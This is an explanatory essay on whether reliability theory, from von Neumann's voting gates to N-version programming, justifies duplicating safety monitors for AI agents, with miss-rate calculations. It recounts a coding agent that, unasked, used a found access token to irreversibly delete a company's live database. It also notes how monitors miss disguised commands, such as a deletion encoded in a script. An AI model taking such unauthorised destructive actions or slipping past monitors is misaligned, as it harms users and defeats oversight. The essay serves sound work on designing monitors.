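# Does redundancy theory justify duplicating an AI system's safety monitors?

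## What does it mean to duplicate or to specialise a safety check?

In engineering, redundancy means giving a system more components than it needs, so that it keeps working when one fails. Some aircraft, for example, carry three copies of parts of their flight controls, so that two working copies can outvote a faulty one. The idea also applies to AI agents, which are language models with access to tools. An agent can run commands, edit files or send payments, and some of those actions do harm, so developers place a safety monitor between the agent and the outside world. The monitor, which may be another model, a set of fixed rules or a person, inspects an action or output and either approves it or raises an alarm. Every monitor makes mistakes, and an obvious remedy is to add a second one. How much the second one helps depends mostly on how often both make the same mistake.

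On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a single command to delete the storage volume. Railway's interface verified the token and carried out the deletion at once, with no way to undo it. Railway later recovered the data, and it now holds such deletions for 48 hours before they become final. The delay makes a mistaken deletion easier to repair but does not help detect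 it.

Several kinds of monitor could have checked that command. A rule layer, which is a set of fixed, hand-written rules, could block any command that contains the name of Railway's deletion function, but it would let the same deletion through if the name were encoded in a script. An LLM judge, which is a large language model used as a monitor, could compare the command with the user's request, but it could misread the request. A person could review the command, but could click "approve" out of habit.

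### Misses, false alarms and independence

A miss occurs when a monitor approves an action it should have stopped, and a false alarm occurs when it objects to an acceptable one. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants make the same distinction. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish a safety system that does not act on demand from one that acts without a demand.

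The miss rate, *p*, is the share of bad actions that a check misses, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of acceptable actions that it flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for an LLM judge that checks the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. The judge missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. Because the sample had only 52 bad actions, the true miss rate could be under 10% or close to 30%. Acceptable actions far outnumber bad ones in ordinary use, so most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low.

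With two or more monitors, the joint miss rate matters more than either rate. It is the share of bad actions that every monitor misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that lets us calculate it. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its judge on the same commands. The testers blocked 143 commands and the judge blocked 937. The judge blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the judge allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and both missed 110, which gives a joint miss rate of 10.4%.

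| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The judge and the tester both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands (10.4%). The judge missed 116 in total (11.0%), so adding the tester would have caught only six more.

Two monitors fail independently if learning that one missed an action gives no information about whether the other did. Their joint miss rate then equals the product of their separate miss rates, which here is 86.4% times 11.0%, or 9.5%. The observed rate was 10.4%, and the gap is large relative to what the testers could add. Testers blocked 13.6% of all commands, so with independent failures they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 that the judge allowed. They blocked 6, so the overlap in errors removed more than half of the second monitor's expected contribution. The testers' poor overall record accounts for most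 of the 110 commands that both monitors missed in this experiment, and people guarding their own systems may do better than paid testers in an unfamiliar one.

### Four kinds of second monitor

The simplest addition is an identical copy, which runs the same design on the same input. Hardware engineers have long used copies this way. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed a computer in which three identical modules compute the same output and a circuit passes on the majority's answer, a scheme they traced to John von Neumann. They were concerned with components that break, such as a transistor that burns out in one module while the other two modules keep working. An LLM judge often fails for a different reason. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its judge had identified the danger in the command but wrongly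 treated something the user said as consent. A second copy of that judge would receive the same conversation and, apart from random variation in its output, would interpret it the same way.

A separately built version does the same job from the same evidence but comes from a different maker or development effort. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alongside three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each judge saw the text of an agent's proposed action and returned one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or review, which refers the action to a person. Identical copies and separately built versions both count as redundant monitors because they repeat a task that another monitor already performs.

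A specialised monitor differs from the others in the threats it covers, the way it works or the evidence it reads. In an online retail example from *Agents as Software* (2026), an agent tries to issue a refund on an order. The monitor's record of the session shows that the customer has not yet shipped the goods back, and one of its rules allows a refund only after the shop has received them, so it blocks the payment. That rule would not have helped PocketOS. Yang's test also included a specialised monitor, a rule layer of 174 text patterns, which reads the same action text as the judges but uses no learned model. Anthropic's system includes one that reads different evidence. This separate probe looks for planted instructions in the files and web pages that the agent reads, while the judge sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

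A partly engaged monitor checks only some of the actions. A developer may have it sample actions at random, hold it in reserve or let another monitor trigger it. Anthropic's judge uses one stage to trigger another. A fast first stage answers yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons through only the actions that the first has flagged. On the 10,000 ordinary calls, the first stage raised about 850 false alarms, and the second cleared all but about 40. On the 52 real bad actions, however, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both, because the second stage can withdraw a correct alarm but doesn't check actions that the first stage let pass.

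These categories can overlap. Anthropic's second stage uses the same model and prompt as the first, except for the final instruction, so it is close to a copy as well as partly engaged.

### Combining the verdicts

A system with several monitors needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. Under the any-alarm rule, the system stops the action if at least one monitor objects. Under the majority rule, the system follows the verdict of more than half the monitors. A developer can also let one monitor's verdict decide and treat the others' verdicts as advisory.

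Suppose that each of *n* monitors misses a share *p* of bad actions and raises false alarms on a share *f* of acceptable ones, and that both kinds of error are independent across monitors. The any-alarm rule lets a bad action through only if every monitor misses it, which happens with probability *p*ⁿ. An acceptable action gets through only if every monitor approves it, which happens with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, or roughly *nf* when *f* is small.

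A majority vote of three monitors misses a bad action if all three miss it, with probability *p*³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), for a total of 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The same reasoning gives a false-alarm rate of 3*f*² − 2*f*³. Lyons and Vanderkulk derived this expression for the reliability of three modules, explicitly assuming independent failures. With one designated monitor, the rates are its own *p* and *f*, however many advisers it has.

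In the table, each monitor misses 10% of bad actions and raises false alarms on 2% of acceptable ones. For comparison, the table also includes one arrangement in which the system stops an action only if two monitors both object.

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, or one designated monitor | 10% | 2% |
| Two monitors, any-alarm rule | 1% | 3.96% |
| Three monitors, any-alarm rule | 0.1% | 5.88% |
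| Three monitors, majority rule | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Two monitors, both must object | 19% | 0.04% |

Out of 1,000 bad actions, a single monitor lets through 100, two monitors under the any-alarm rule let through 10, and three let through one. Out of 10,000 acceptable actions, false alarms rise from 200 to 396 and then to 588, and each one has to be dealt with. Industrial safety engineers are familiar with this trade-off. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) describes the any-alarm rule as two switches in series, either of which can cut the power and shut the plant down. The arrangement fails dangerously only if both switches fail. Instrumentation Tools' *1oo2 Voting Architecture* notes that it also shuts the plant down needlessly twice as often as a single switch, because a fault in either switch is enough.

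A majority vote of three monitors improves on a single monitor in both columns, letting through 28 of 1,000 bad actions and stopping about 12 of 10,000 acceptable ones. But two monitors under the any-alarm rule miss fewer bad actions, and two that must both object raise fewer false alarms. PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for the process industries, gives the same ranking for industrial shutdown systems. The choice therefore depends on how much harm each error does. If one miss can destroy a database and a false alarm only makes the agent retry, the any-alarm rule is attractive.

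A majority helps only when the individual monitors are right more often than wrong. The reduction in misses, *p* − (3*p*² − 2*p*³), equals *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), which is positive when *p* is below one half and negative above it. The same holds for *f*. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands, which puts them above that threshold. If three such testers judged each command independently, their majority would miss about 95%. The any-alarm rule has no such threshold for misses, and with the same three testers it would lower the miss rate to about 65%.

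An action that every monitor approves goes ahead under any voting rule, so no rule can bring the miss rate below the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that every monitor misses. For the three monitors in the table, that minimum is 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%), but this calculation is valid only if their errors are independent.

Without assuming that the monitors' errors are independent, we can infer little from their separate miss rates about how often both miss the same action. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad actions, the share that both miss can range from zero, if their errors never coincide, to the full 10%, if they always do and the second monitor therefore prevents nothing. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) treats uncorrelated errors as the main determinant of how much risk a second check removes, ahead of the AI system's own accuracy.

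Yang measured both cases on 560 test actions that a monitor should have blocked, counting a referral to a person as a catch. The rule layer missed 13.4% of them and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed 1.3%, or 7 actions. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The second judge therefore roughly halved the misses, whereas independent errors would have cut them by about nine tenths. A developer cannot tell from this calculation which result to expect, because that depends on how often the monitors' errors coincide and why.

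## What does reliability theory prove about voting among unreliable copies?

The formula for a majority of three comes from a theory of computers built from vacuum tubes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) concluded that a machine can be reliable even if every part of it sometimes fails, provided that the parts fail rarely enough and independently.

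His machine is a network of simple parts, now called logic gates. Each gate takes yes-or-no inputs and produces one yes-or-no output. Each time a gate operates, its output is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of its inputs or what the other gates do.

Even a small error probability *e* ruins a long computation. A gate can store one bit by feeding its output back into its input. Suppose it flips the bit by mistake with probability *e* on each cycle. If the bit is right with probability *r* now, it is right with probability (1 − *e*)*r* + *e*(1 − *r*) one cycle later, so its margin over a coin toss, *r* − ½, is multiplied by 1 − 2*e* every cycle. At *e* = 0.5%, a bit that starts out right is right only 68% of the time after 100 cycles, and after 1,000 cycles it carries practically no information about its original value.

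### The error after one vote

Von Neumann's first remedy was to build three copies of a network, feed all three the same data, and pass their outputs to a gate that reports the majority. Let *h* be the probability that any one copy is wrong, and let *e* now be the probability that the voting gate fails. If the copies err independently, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3*h*² − 2*h*³, as in the previous section.

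The final output can then be wrong in two ways. Either the majority is wrong and the voter reports it faithfully, or the majority is right and the voter garbles it. (If the majority is wrong and the voter also fails, the two mistakes cancel.) Adding the two probabilities gives

(1 − *e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³) + *e*(1 − 3*h*² + 2*h*³) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³).

If three copies are each wrong 10% of the time, the output is wrong 2.8% of the time with a perfect voter. A voter that fails 1% of the time raises that to 3.7%, and one that fails 8% of the time raises it to 10.4%, slightly worse than using one copy without a vote.

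The output error never falls below *e*, however good the copies are. Von Neumann noted that this holds for any machine with a single output line, because the machine cannot be more reliable than the last gate, which produces the answer. A second vote to check the first doesn't remove the problem, since another unreliable gate has to take that vote. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared the difficulty to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

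### Why voting stops working at one in six

A large machine has to vote repeatedly because every step of computation adds new errors. The table therefore shows the result of applying the formula repeatedly, with the output error of one vote as the input error *h* of the next. It starts from copies that are wrong 10% of the time.

| Voter's error *e* | After 1 vote | After 2 | After 3 | In the long run |
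|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 8% | 10.4% | 10.5% | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 21.7% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 50% |

In the bottom row the process ends at a coin toss. To find where the change happens, look for error levels that a vote leaves as they are, which means setting the formula equal to *h*. One solution is always *h* = ½, because the majority of three coin tosses is itself a coin toss. Dividing that solution out leaves a quadratic equation:

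(1 − 2*e*)*h*² − (1 − 2*e*)*h* + *e* = 0.

*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) derives the limit from the discriminant of this equation, (1 − 2*e*)(1 − 6*e*), which is positive only when *e* is below 1/6. In that range, repeated voting brings any starting error that is less than one half to a stable level of roughly *e* + 3*e*². Once *e* reaches 1/6, the quadratic has no solution below one half, and every vote makes the signal worse, however good the copies were at the start.

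When the copies are only slightly better than chance, a vote among three multiplies their small advantage by 1.5, while the voter's own failures multiply it by 1 − 2*e*. These effects cancel when 1.5 × (1 − 2*e*) = 1, which gives the limit *e* = 1/6. More copies amplify the advantage further, so voting can still help with a less reliable voter. The limit rises to 23.3% for a majority of five and 29.7% for a majority of nine, according to Sun's general formula. Extra copies can therefore keep voting better than not voting when the voter is worse, but they cannot reduce the output error below *e*.

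### Tripling a whole machine

The limit of 1/6 applies to a gate whose three inputs ought to be identical. Most gates in a computer combine signals that are supposed to differ, so they cannot correct a wrong input by majority vote. Any of the three inputs may be wrong, each with probability up to *h*, and the gate itself may fail with probability *e*. For these gates, von Neumann could therefore guarantee only that the output error is at most *e* + 3*h*, which is always more than *h*.

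His construction therefore alternates the two kinds of gate. A layer of voting gates reduces the error, and then a layer of computing gates raises it again. The scheme is stable if the error after both layers is no larger than before them:

*e* + 3[*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³)] ≤ *h*.

An acceptable *h* exists only when *e*, the gates' failure rate, is below 0.73%. At that limit, each output is wrong about 6% of the time. Keeping output errors to 2% or less requires gates that fail at most 0.41% of the time. The requirement on a whole machine is more than twenty times stricter than the one on a single vote.

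The amount of equipment required is a much bigger problem than the threshold. Each vote needs three copies of everything that leads up to it, including the earlier votes. Each added step therefore roughly triples the equipment, and a computation *m* steps deep needs about 3^*m* times as many gates. Von Neumann considered 160 steps nothing unusual for a conventional calculation. At that depth the factor is about 2 × 10⁷⁶, which he placed somewhat above the estimated number of electrons in the universe. He called the procedure impractical, and Shannon thought it had only logical importance.

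### Multiplexing

Von Neumann's second construction avoids the steep growth in size and the dependence on one last gate. It carries every signal on a bundle of *N* lines, with *N* in the thousands. The bundle means yes if at least 93% of the lines carry a yes, and no if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. A few failed parts can no longer cause a malfunction, because that takes wrong values on more than 7% of the lines.

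A multiplexed machine replaces each gate with *N* gates side by side, each of which takes one line from every input bundle. If 4% of the lines in each of two input bundles are wrong, close to 8% of the output lines can be wrong, which is past the limit. The bundle therefore goes through what von Neumann called a restoring organ after each step of computation. The simplest version splits every line into three, rearranges the lines, and feeds them in groups of three to majority gates. Apart from new errors from the majority gates, a share *a* of wrong lines becomes 3*a*² − 2*a*³, so 8% falls to 1.8%.

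The lines must be rearranged before the vote because the three lines from one split are copies of a single line, so they always agree and a vote among them corrects nothing. Von Neumann inserted a "randomizing" permutation, a fixed but well-mixed wiring pattern, so that each majority gate receives lines from unrelated places in the bundle. The designer can treat the three inputs as independent and use the voting formula only after this rearrangement.

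The restoring organ also strengthens whatever value most lines already carry, whether or not it is correct. If 60% of the input lines are wrong, 65% of the output lines will be wrong, and further passes make the wrong answer nearly unanimous.

For the full calculation, von Neumann used gates with two inputs that output a no only when both inputs are yes (now called NAND gates). He found that multiplexing works only if *e* is below 0.0107. Above that level, enlarging the bundle cannot reduce the risk of malfunction below some fixed value. He then took *e* = 0.005, so that each gate fails once in 200 operations, and estimated how often a multiplexed gate would malfunction. The right-hand column of the table shows the values Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, recalculated from von Neumann's formula.

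| Lines in a bundle | Probability of malfunction (1952) | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.08 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.68 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.52 × 10⁻²³ |

With bundles of 1,000 lines, a multiplexed gate malfunctions more often than a single gate, so bundles of that size are hardly worth using. Each additional 1,000 lines cuts the risk of malfunction by a factor of roughly ten or less.

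Von Neumann's example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. The tubes perform about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations in eight hours, so each operation may fail with a probability of at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Interpolating in the table gives bundles of 14,000 lines. Increasing the bundles by 25%, to 17,500 lines, would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable. But even bundles of 14,000 lines require 42,000 gates in place of each original one, because the restoring organ adds two layers of gates to the one that computes. If each tube is one gate, the 2,500 tubes become 105 million. He thought this was out of reach for the technology of his time, though not for something like a brain, which has a very large number of very small parts.

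With multiplexing, parts that fail once in 200 operations can make up a machine that practically never fails. This works only because independent errors across thousands of lines almost never flip most of the lines at once by chance. The benefit disappears if one cause can flip most of them together.

### What von Neumann set aside

When von Neumann introduced the probability *e* in his lectures, he described two possible assumptions. Under the simpler one, a gate fails independently of everything else. Under the other, which he called "a good deal more realistic", failures depend on the state of the network and on each other. He used the simpler assumption for the rest of the lectures.

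Even his more realistic version still requires that, in every state of the machine, a gate fails with a probability of at most *e*. Anthropic's judge misread a user's remark as consent, and if it would have misread the same conversation on most attempts, it broke that condition too. A monitor can have a low miss rate on average and still be almost certain to fail on some inputs.

He was just as explicit about the conditions for a single vote. The formula with 3*h*² − 2*h*³ holds if the three inputs err independently and ought to be identical. Without independence, a majority can do worse than one copy. Suppose each of three copies is wrong 10% of the time, and whenever one of them errs, exactly one other errs with it. The majority is then wrong 15% of the time. (Why separately built components tend to fail together is a matter for the next section.)

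Von Neumann called it unrealistic to give every gate the same constant probability of failure. A gate might fail more often on some combinations of inputs, its behaviour might drift over time, and some gates might be less reliable than others. He did not attempt the calculation for failure probabilities that vary in these ways.

His other warning is that if a signal feeds back to the part that produced it, a machine can, in his words, remember its mistakes and go on perpetuating them. His example was a memory element that fires at every second time step and stores one bit by whether it fires at even or odd times. A single error switches it to the wrong times, and it stays there until another error happens to switch it back. Without the rearranged wiring, a bundle of *N* such elements is just *N* separate memories, each as prone to error as a single element.

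### Voting inside a computer

Von Neumann studied momentary faults, after which a gate works normally again. A decade later, Lyons and Vanderkulk studied how triple modular redundancy (TMR) affects reliability when parts fail permanently. They had in mind space and military computers that nobody could repair during a mission.

The majority formula also applies to survival, so three modules with perfect voting are more reliable than one module only if *R*, the probability that a module survives the mission, is above one half. For a machine that fails at a constant rate, *R* falls steadily with time, so tripling raises the chance of survival on short missions and lowers it on long ones. If a mission is as long as the computer's average time to failure, one computer has a 37% chance of surviving it, while three complete computers with a vote at the end have a 31% chance. The three do worse because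 at least two must last the whole mission, and each is more likely than not to fail before the end.

Lyons and Vanderkulk's solution was to divide the computer into *m* modules, triple each one, and let every module take its input from a vote among the three copies of the module before it. A small module is much more likely to survive than a whole computer, so each vote takes place where *R* is close to one and the gain is largest. The next vote also corrects a failed module's output, so the failure affects only its own stage. With perfect voters, 60 modules are enough for a reliability of 95% on the same mission.

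Real voters break too. The two engineers gave each copy of a module its own voter, so that no single voter could bring the computer down, and counted a voter's failure as a failure of the module behind it. The reliability of the whole is then

(3*R*ᵥ²*R*₀^(2/*m*) − 2*R*ᵥ³*R*₀^(3/*m*))^*m*,

where *R*₀ is the reliability of the original computer and *R*ᵥ that of the voting circuitry in front of one module. As *m* grows, the modules become more reliable but the voters become more numerous, and with too many of them the reliability drops towards zero. The best division makes each module about as likely to fail as its voter. In a machine where failures are proportional to size, the voters then take up as much equipment as the tripled modules, and the complete computer is about six times as large as the original.

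The next table applies this to the long mission, with voters that are 99.9% reliable in every row that has real ones.

| Design | Size | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | 1 | 37% |
| Three whole computers, one perfect vote | about 3 | 31% |
| 67 tripled modules | 3.2 | 95% |
| 500 tripled modules | 4.5 | 98.7% |
| 1,000 tripled modules (the optimum) | 6 | 98.8% |

Most of the benefit requires little extra equipment. Going from 67 modules to 1,000 nearly doubles the size and gains less than four percentage points, though it cuts the remaining failures by about three quarters. The second and third rows use almost the same amount of equipment but differ in where the votes take place.

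This result is less encouraging for safety monitors than it first appears. Three LLM judges that each reach a verdict and then vote once resemble the three whole computers in the second row. They can still improve on one judge if each is right more often than wrong. But the large gains in the lower rows depend on intermediate results matching exactly, and two judges can reach the same correct verdict through differently worded reasoning.

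Lyons and Vanderkulk also found cases where a single part is better than three. Some parts, such as the generator of a computer's timing pulses, drive many modules. An engineer could install three generators without voters, each driving one copy of every module. But if one generator breaks, it disables a third of all the modules at once, and both remaining copies of every module then have to work perfectly. With generators of equal quality, a single generator becomes the safer choice once the mission lasts longer than about 20% of the average time to failure of the equipment the generator drives.

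They tested the rule by simulating a hypothetical computer and breaking components at random until the machine failed. Tripling such parts only where the rule recommended it made the machine more reliable than tripling all of them or none. They advised starting with the most reliable components and the simplest adequate design, then adding redundancy to those. A later section discusses whether to spend a fixed budget on one good component or three cheaper ones.

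### Later limits on noise and size

Von Neumann's figures of 0.73% and 1.07% apply only to his constructions, and a better design might tolerate higher error rates. Later mathematicians looked for limits that hold for every design. Most of their exact results concern formulas, which are circuits where each gate passes its output to only one other gate.

*Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1988) gave the first proof that no formula can compute reliably once its gates' error rate exceeds some limit lower than 1/2. For gates with three inputs, its upper bound on that limit was 1/3. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Hajek and Weller, 1991) then found the exact limit, 1/6. Von Neumann's limit for a single vote is therefore the limit for any formula made of three-input gates, whether or not it uses voting. *On the Maximum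 Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs, and its limits agree with the 23.3% and 29.7% given above for five and nine inputs.

Hajek and Weller's proof that reliable computation is possible right up to a failure rate of 1/6 requires gates that fail with a constant probability the designer knows precisely. If the designer knows only an upper bound on the failure rate, reliable computation had been proved possible at the time only up to about 8.4%. For circuits in which one gate can feed several others, a gap remains between the failure rates that designers can tolerate and those that provably make reliable computation impossible. Sun gives the impossibility limit for three-input gates as about 21%.

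Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) compare the old and new limits in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*. Von Neumann's tripling scheme needed gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time, but formulas with a better computing gate tolerate any failure rate below 16.7%. For two-input NAND gates, the limit rose from 1.07% to 8.9%. Tan and colleagues also let the lines carry a third value that signals an error. Two-input gates can then tolerate noise up to 16.7%, because a gate that receives two conflicting signals can report the conflict instead of passing on one of them arbitrarily.

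Other work has measured how much extra equipment reliability requires. Von Neumann's multiplexing multiplies the number of gates by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the machine's size, and for some tasks nothing cheaper is possible. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, proved this for the parity function, which reports whether an odd number of its inputs are yes. (Two Soviet mathematicians, Dobrushin and Ortyukov, had announced the result in 1977, but their proof had errors.)

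Changing any single input changes the parity, so the circuit has to read every input correctly. If each wire garbles its signal with probability *d*, then all *k* wires that carry one input are wrong together with probability *d*^*k*. This can happen to any of the *n* inputs, so *k* has to grow with the logarithm of *n* to keep the total risk down. The circuit therefore needs on the order of *n* log *n* gates, while a noise-free circuit needs about *n*.

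Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, generalised this to any function using its sensitivity, the largest number of inputs that can each reverse the output on their own. A function of sensitivity *s* needs on the order of *s* log *s* noisy gates. The any-alarm rule, which computes the logical OR of *n* monitors' alarms, has sensitivity *n*, because when all the monitors approve, an alarm from any one of them reverses the decision. *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* reaches the same conclusion for logical OR. This would matter to someone who had to build the voter from noisy parts, but an ordinary processor is reliable enough to combine a handful of verdicts directly.

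Under these bounds, a logarithmic factor of redundancy is always enough, and Gál reports in *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity* that almost all functions need only a constant factor. These results assume that faults are random and independent. Gál also considered an adversary who chooses which gates fail, and in that case the guarantee no longer holds, because the adversary can destroy the gate that produces the final answer.

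### The premises behind an appeal to the theorem

Someone who cites von Neumann in favour of duplicate monitors relies on five premises, each of which enters the proof at a particular step.

The question being voted on must have a definite right answer. A logic network computes a fixed function, so its copies should always agree, and any disagreement means something broke. Whether a command deletes a storage volume also has a definite answer, but whether the user agreed to it sometimes doesn't. If monitors apply different standards of consent, their vote only shows which standard is more common among them.

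Every copy must receive correct inputs. Von Neumann gave all his machines the same data and asked only whether they processed it properly, not whether it was true. If the record of an agent's action leaves out what a script will do when it runs, three monitors reading that record can all work perfectly and still approve a script that deletes a database.

Majority voting reduces errors only when they vary randomly from run to run. Suppose an LLM judge misses 10% of bad actions. A majority vote over three independent runs lowers the miss rate to 2.8% if the judge has a one-in-ten chance of missing each action, but leaves it at 10% if the judge always misses the same tenth. The judge's average miss rate is 10% either way, so a developer has to run it several times on the same actions to tell which case applies.

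The voter must be reliable. This premise is usually the easiest to satisfy, since a few lines of ordinary code can count verdicts almost without error. It becomes a restriction when a person or another model weighs the verdicts and decides, because that decision-maker's error rate is then *e*, and adding monitors cannot bring the system's error rate below it.

Finally, each copy must be right more often than wrong on the action under review, and high average accuracy over all actions does not guarantee this. If a judge misses a certain kind of disguised command 70% of the time, a majority of three copies with independent errors will miss it 78% of the time, even if the judge catches nine out of ten bad actions overall.

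## Why do separately built components fail on the same inputs?

Von Neumann's gates fail by chance, so a second gate of the same design adds protection. Software usually fails because its design contains a mistake, and an identical copy contains the same mistake. Engineers therefore turned to N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system votes on the outputs. They hoped that teams with no contact would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such programs will still tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

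### The difficulty of an input

The model, developed at NASA, treats both the input and the program as random draws. The program is drawn from all those a team could have written from the same specification. The difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the share of those possible programs that fail on it.

Suppose two teams work without any contact, so that their programs are independent draws. On a given input *x*, both programs fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs:

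P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The last step follows from the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is the average failure rate squared, which is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, and otherwise it is positive. So when some inputs are harder than others, programs written without contact fail together more often than this.

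Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another each lands tails 60% of the time. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of tosses instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, but a tail on one makes it slightly more likely that the 60% condition holds, and therefore that the other coin lands tails too.

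Separately built programs can fail together far more often than independence would predict when some inputs are harder than others. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. On each of the other four, between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A randomly drawn program fails 0.58% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. Once one program has failed, the other fails with a probability of 64%, because the input must be one of the four hard ones.

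In this example, two identical copies would fail together whenever the original fails, which is 0.58% of the time. Separately built programs therefore do better than copies, but worse than they would if their failures were independent. Copies can avoid some shared failures if they run under slightly different conditions. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, in which two copies of the same software ran slightly out of step. The pair survived 82% of software-caused failures, because many errors appeared only in a particular internal state that the two machines did not share.

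Programs that rarely fail can still tend to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on about one input in 5,000. On 99% of the inputs, no program fails, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote among five versions cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but it would cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough with independent failures.

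These results are averages over all the pairs or groups of programs that teams might have written. A particular pair can do better than average, and two programs could even fail on separate inputs, but nobody can know that without testing them together. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that knowing two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands does not justify claiming that the pair fails once in a million. The next section describes John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment, which tested the independence assumption on 27 real programs.

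### A floor under the joint miss rate

For safety monitors, the inputs that matter are bad actions, and the difficulty of an action is the probability that a monitor of a given kind misses it. Suppose every monitor of one kind misses the same 5% of bad actions, perhaps because the record it reads leaves out what a script will do. Each monitor also misses any of the other 95% with probability 5%, independently of the others. The joint miss rate of *n* monitors is then

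5% + 95% × (5%)ⁿ.

One monitor misses 9.75% of bad actions, two together miss 5.24%, and three miss 5.01%. Adding more monitors never brings the miss rate below 5%. If the monitors failed independently, two would miss only 0.95% and three would miss 0.09%.

A developer who relied on the independence formula would expect three monitors to meet a target of one miss per 1,000 bad actions, but they would actually miss 50. The second monitor still removes almost half of the misses. The third removes about two more, and a fourth removes practically none.

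Adding copies cannot meet every reliability target if some bad actions defeat every copy. Under the any-alarm rule, the miss rate cannot fall below the share of bad actions that every monitor is certain to miss. This limit is higher under the majority rule, because a large group of monitors voting by majority will almost always miss any action that each monitor is more likely to miss than to catch. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which no number of voting programs could bring the failure rate below five in a million, and another in which seven versions were best and adding more made the system worse.

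Testing two monitors together does not reveal whether the miss rate has a floor. In a different population, 18.2% of bad actions are hard to catch. Each monitor misses each of these with probability 53.7% and always catches the rest. One monitor again misses 9.75% of all bad actions, and two together again miss 5.24%, but the miss rates for larger groups are very different.

| Arrangement | Independent failures | 5% defeat every monitor | 18.2% defeat each monitor about half the time |
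|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9.75% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| Two, any-alarm rule | 0.95% | 5.24% | 5.24% |
| Three, any-alarm rule | 0.09% | 5.01% | 2.81% |
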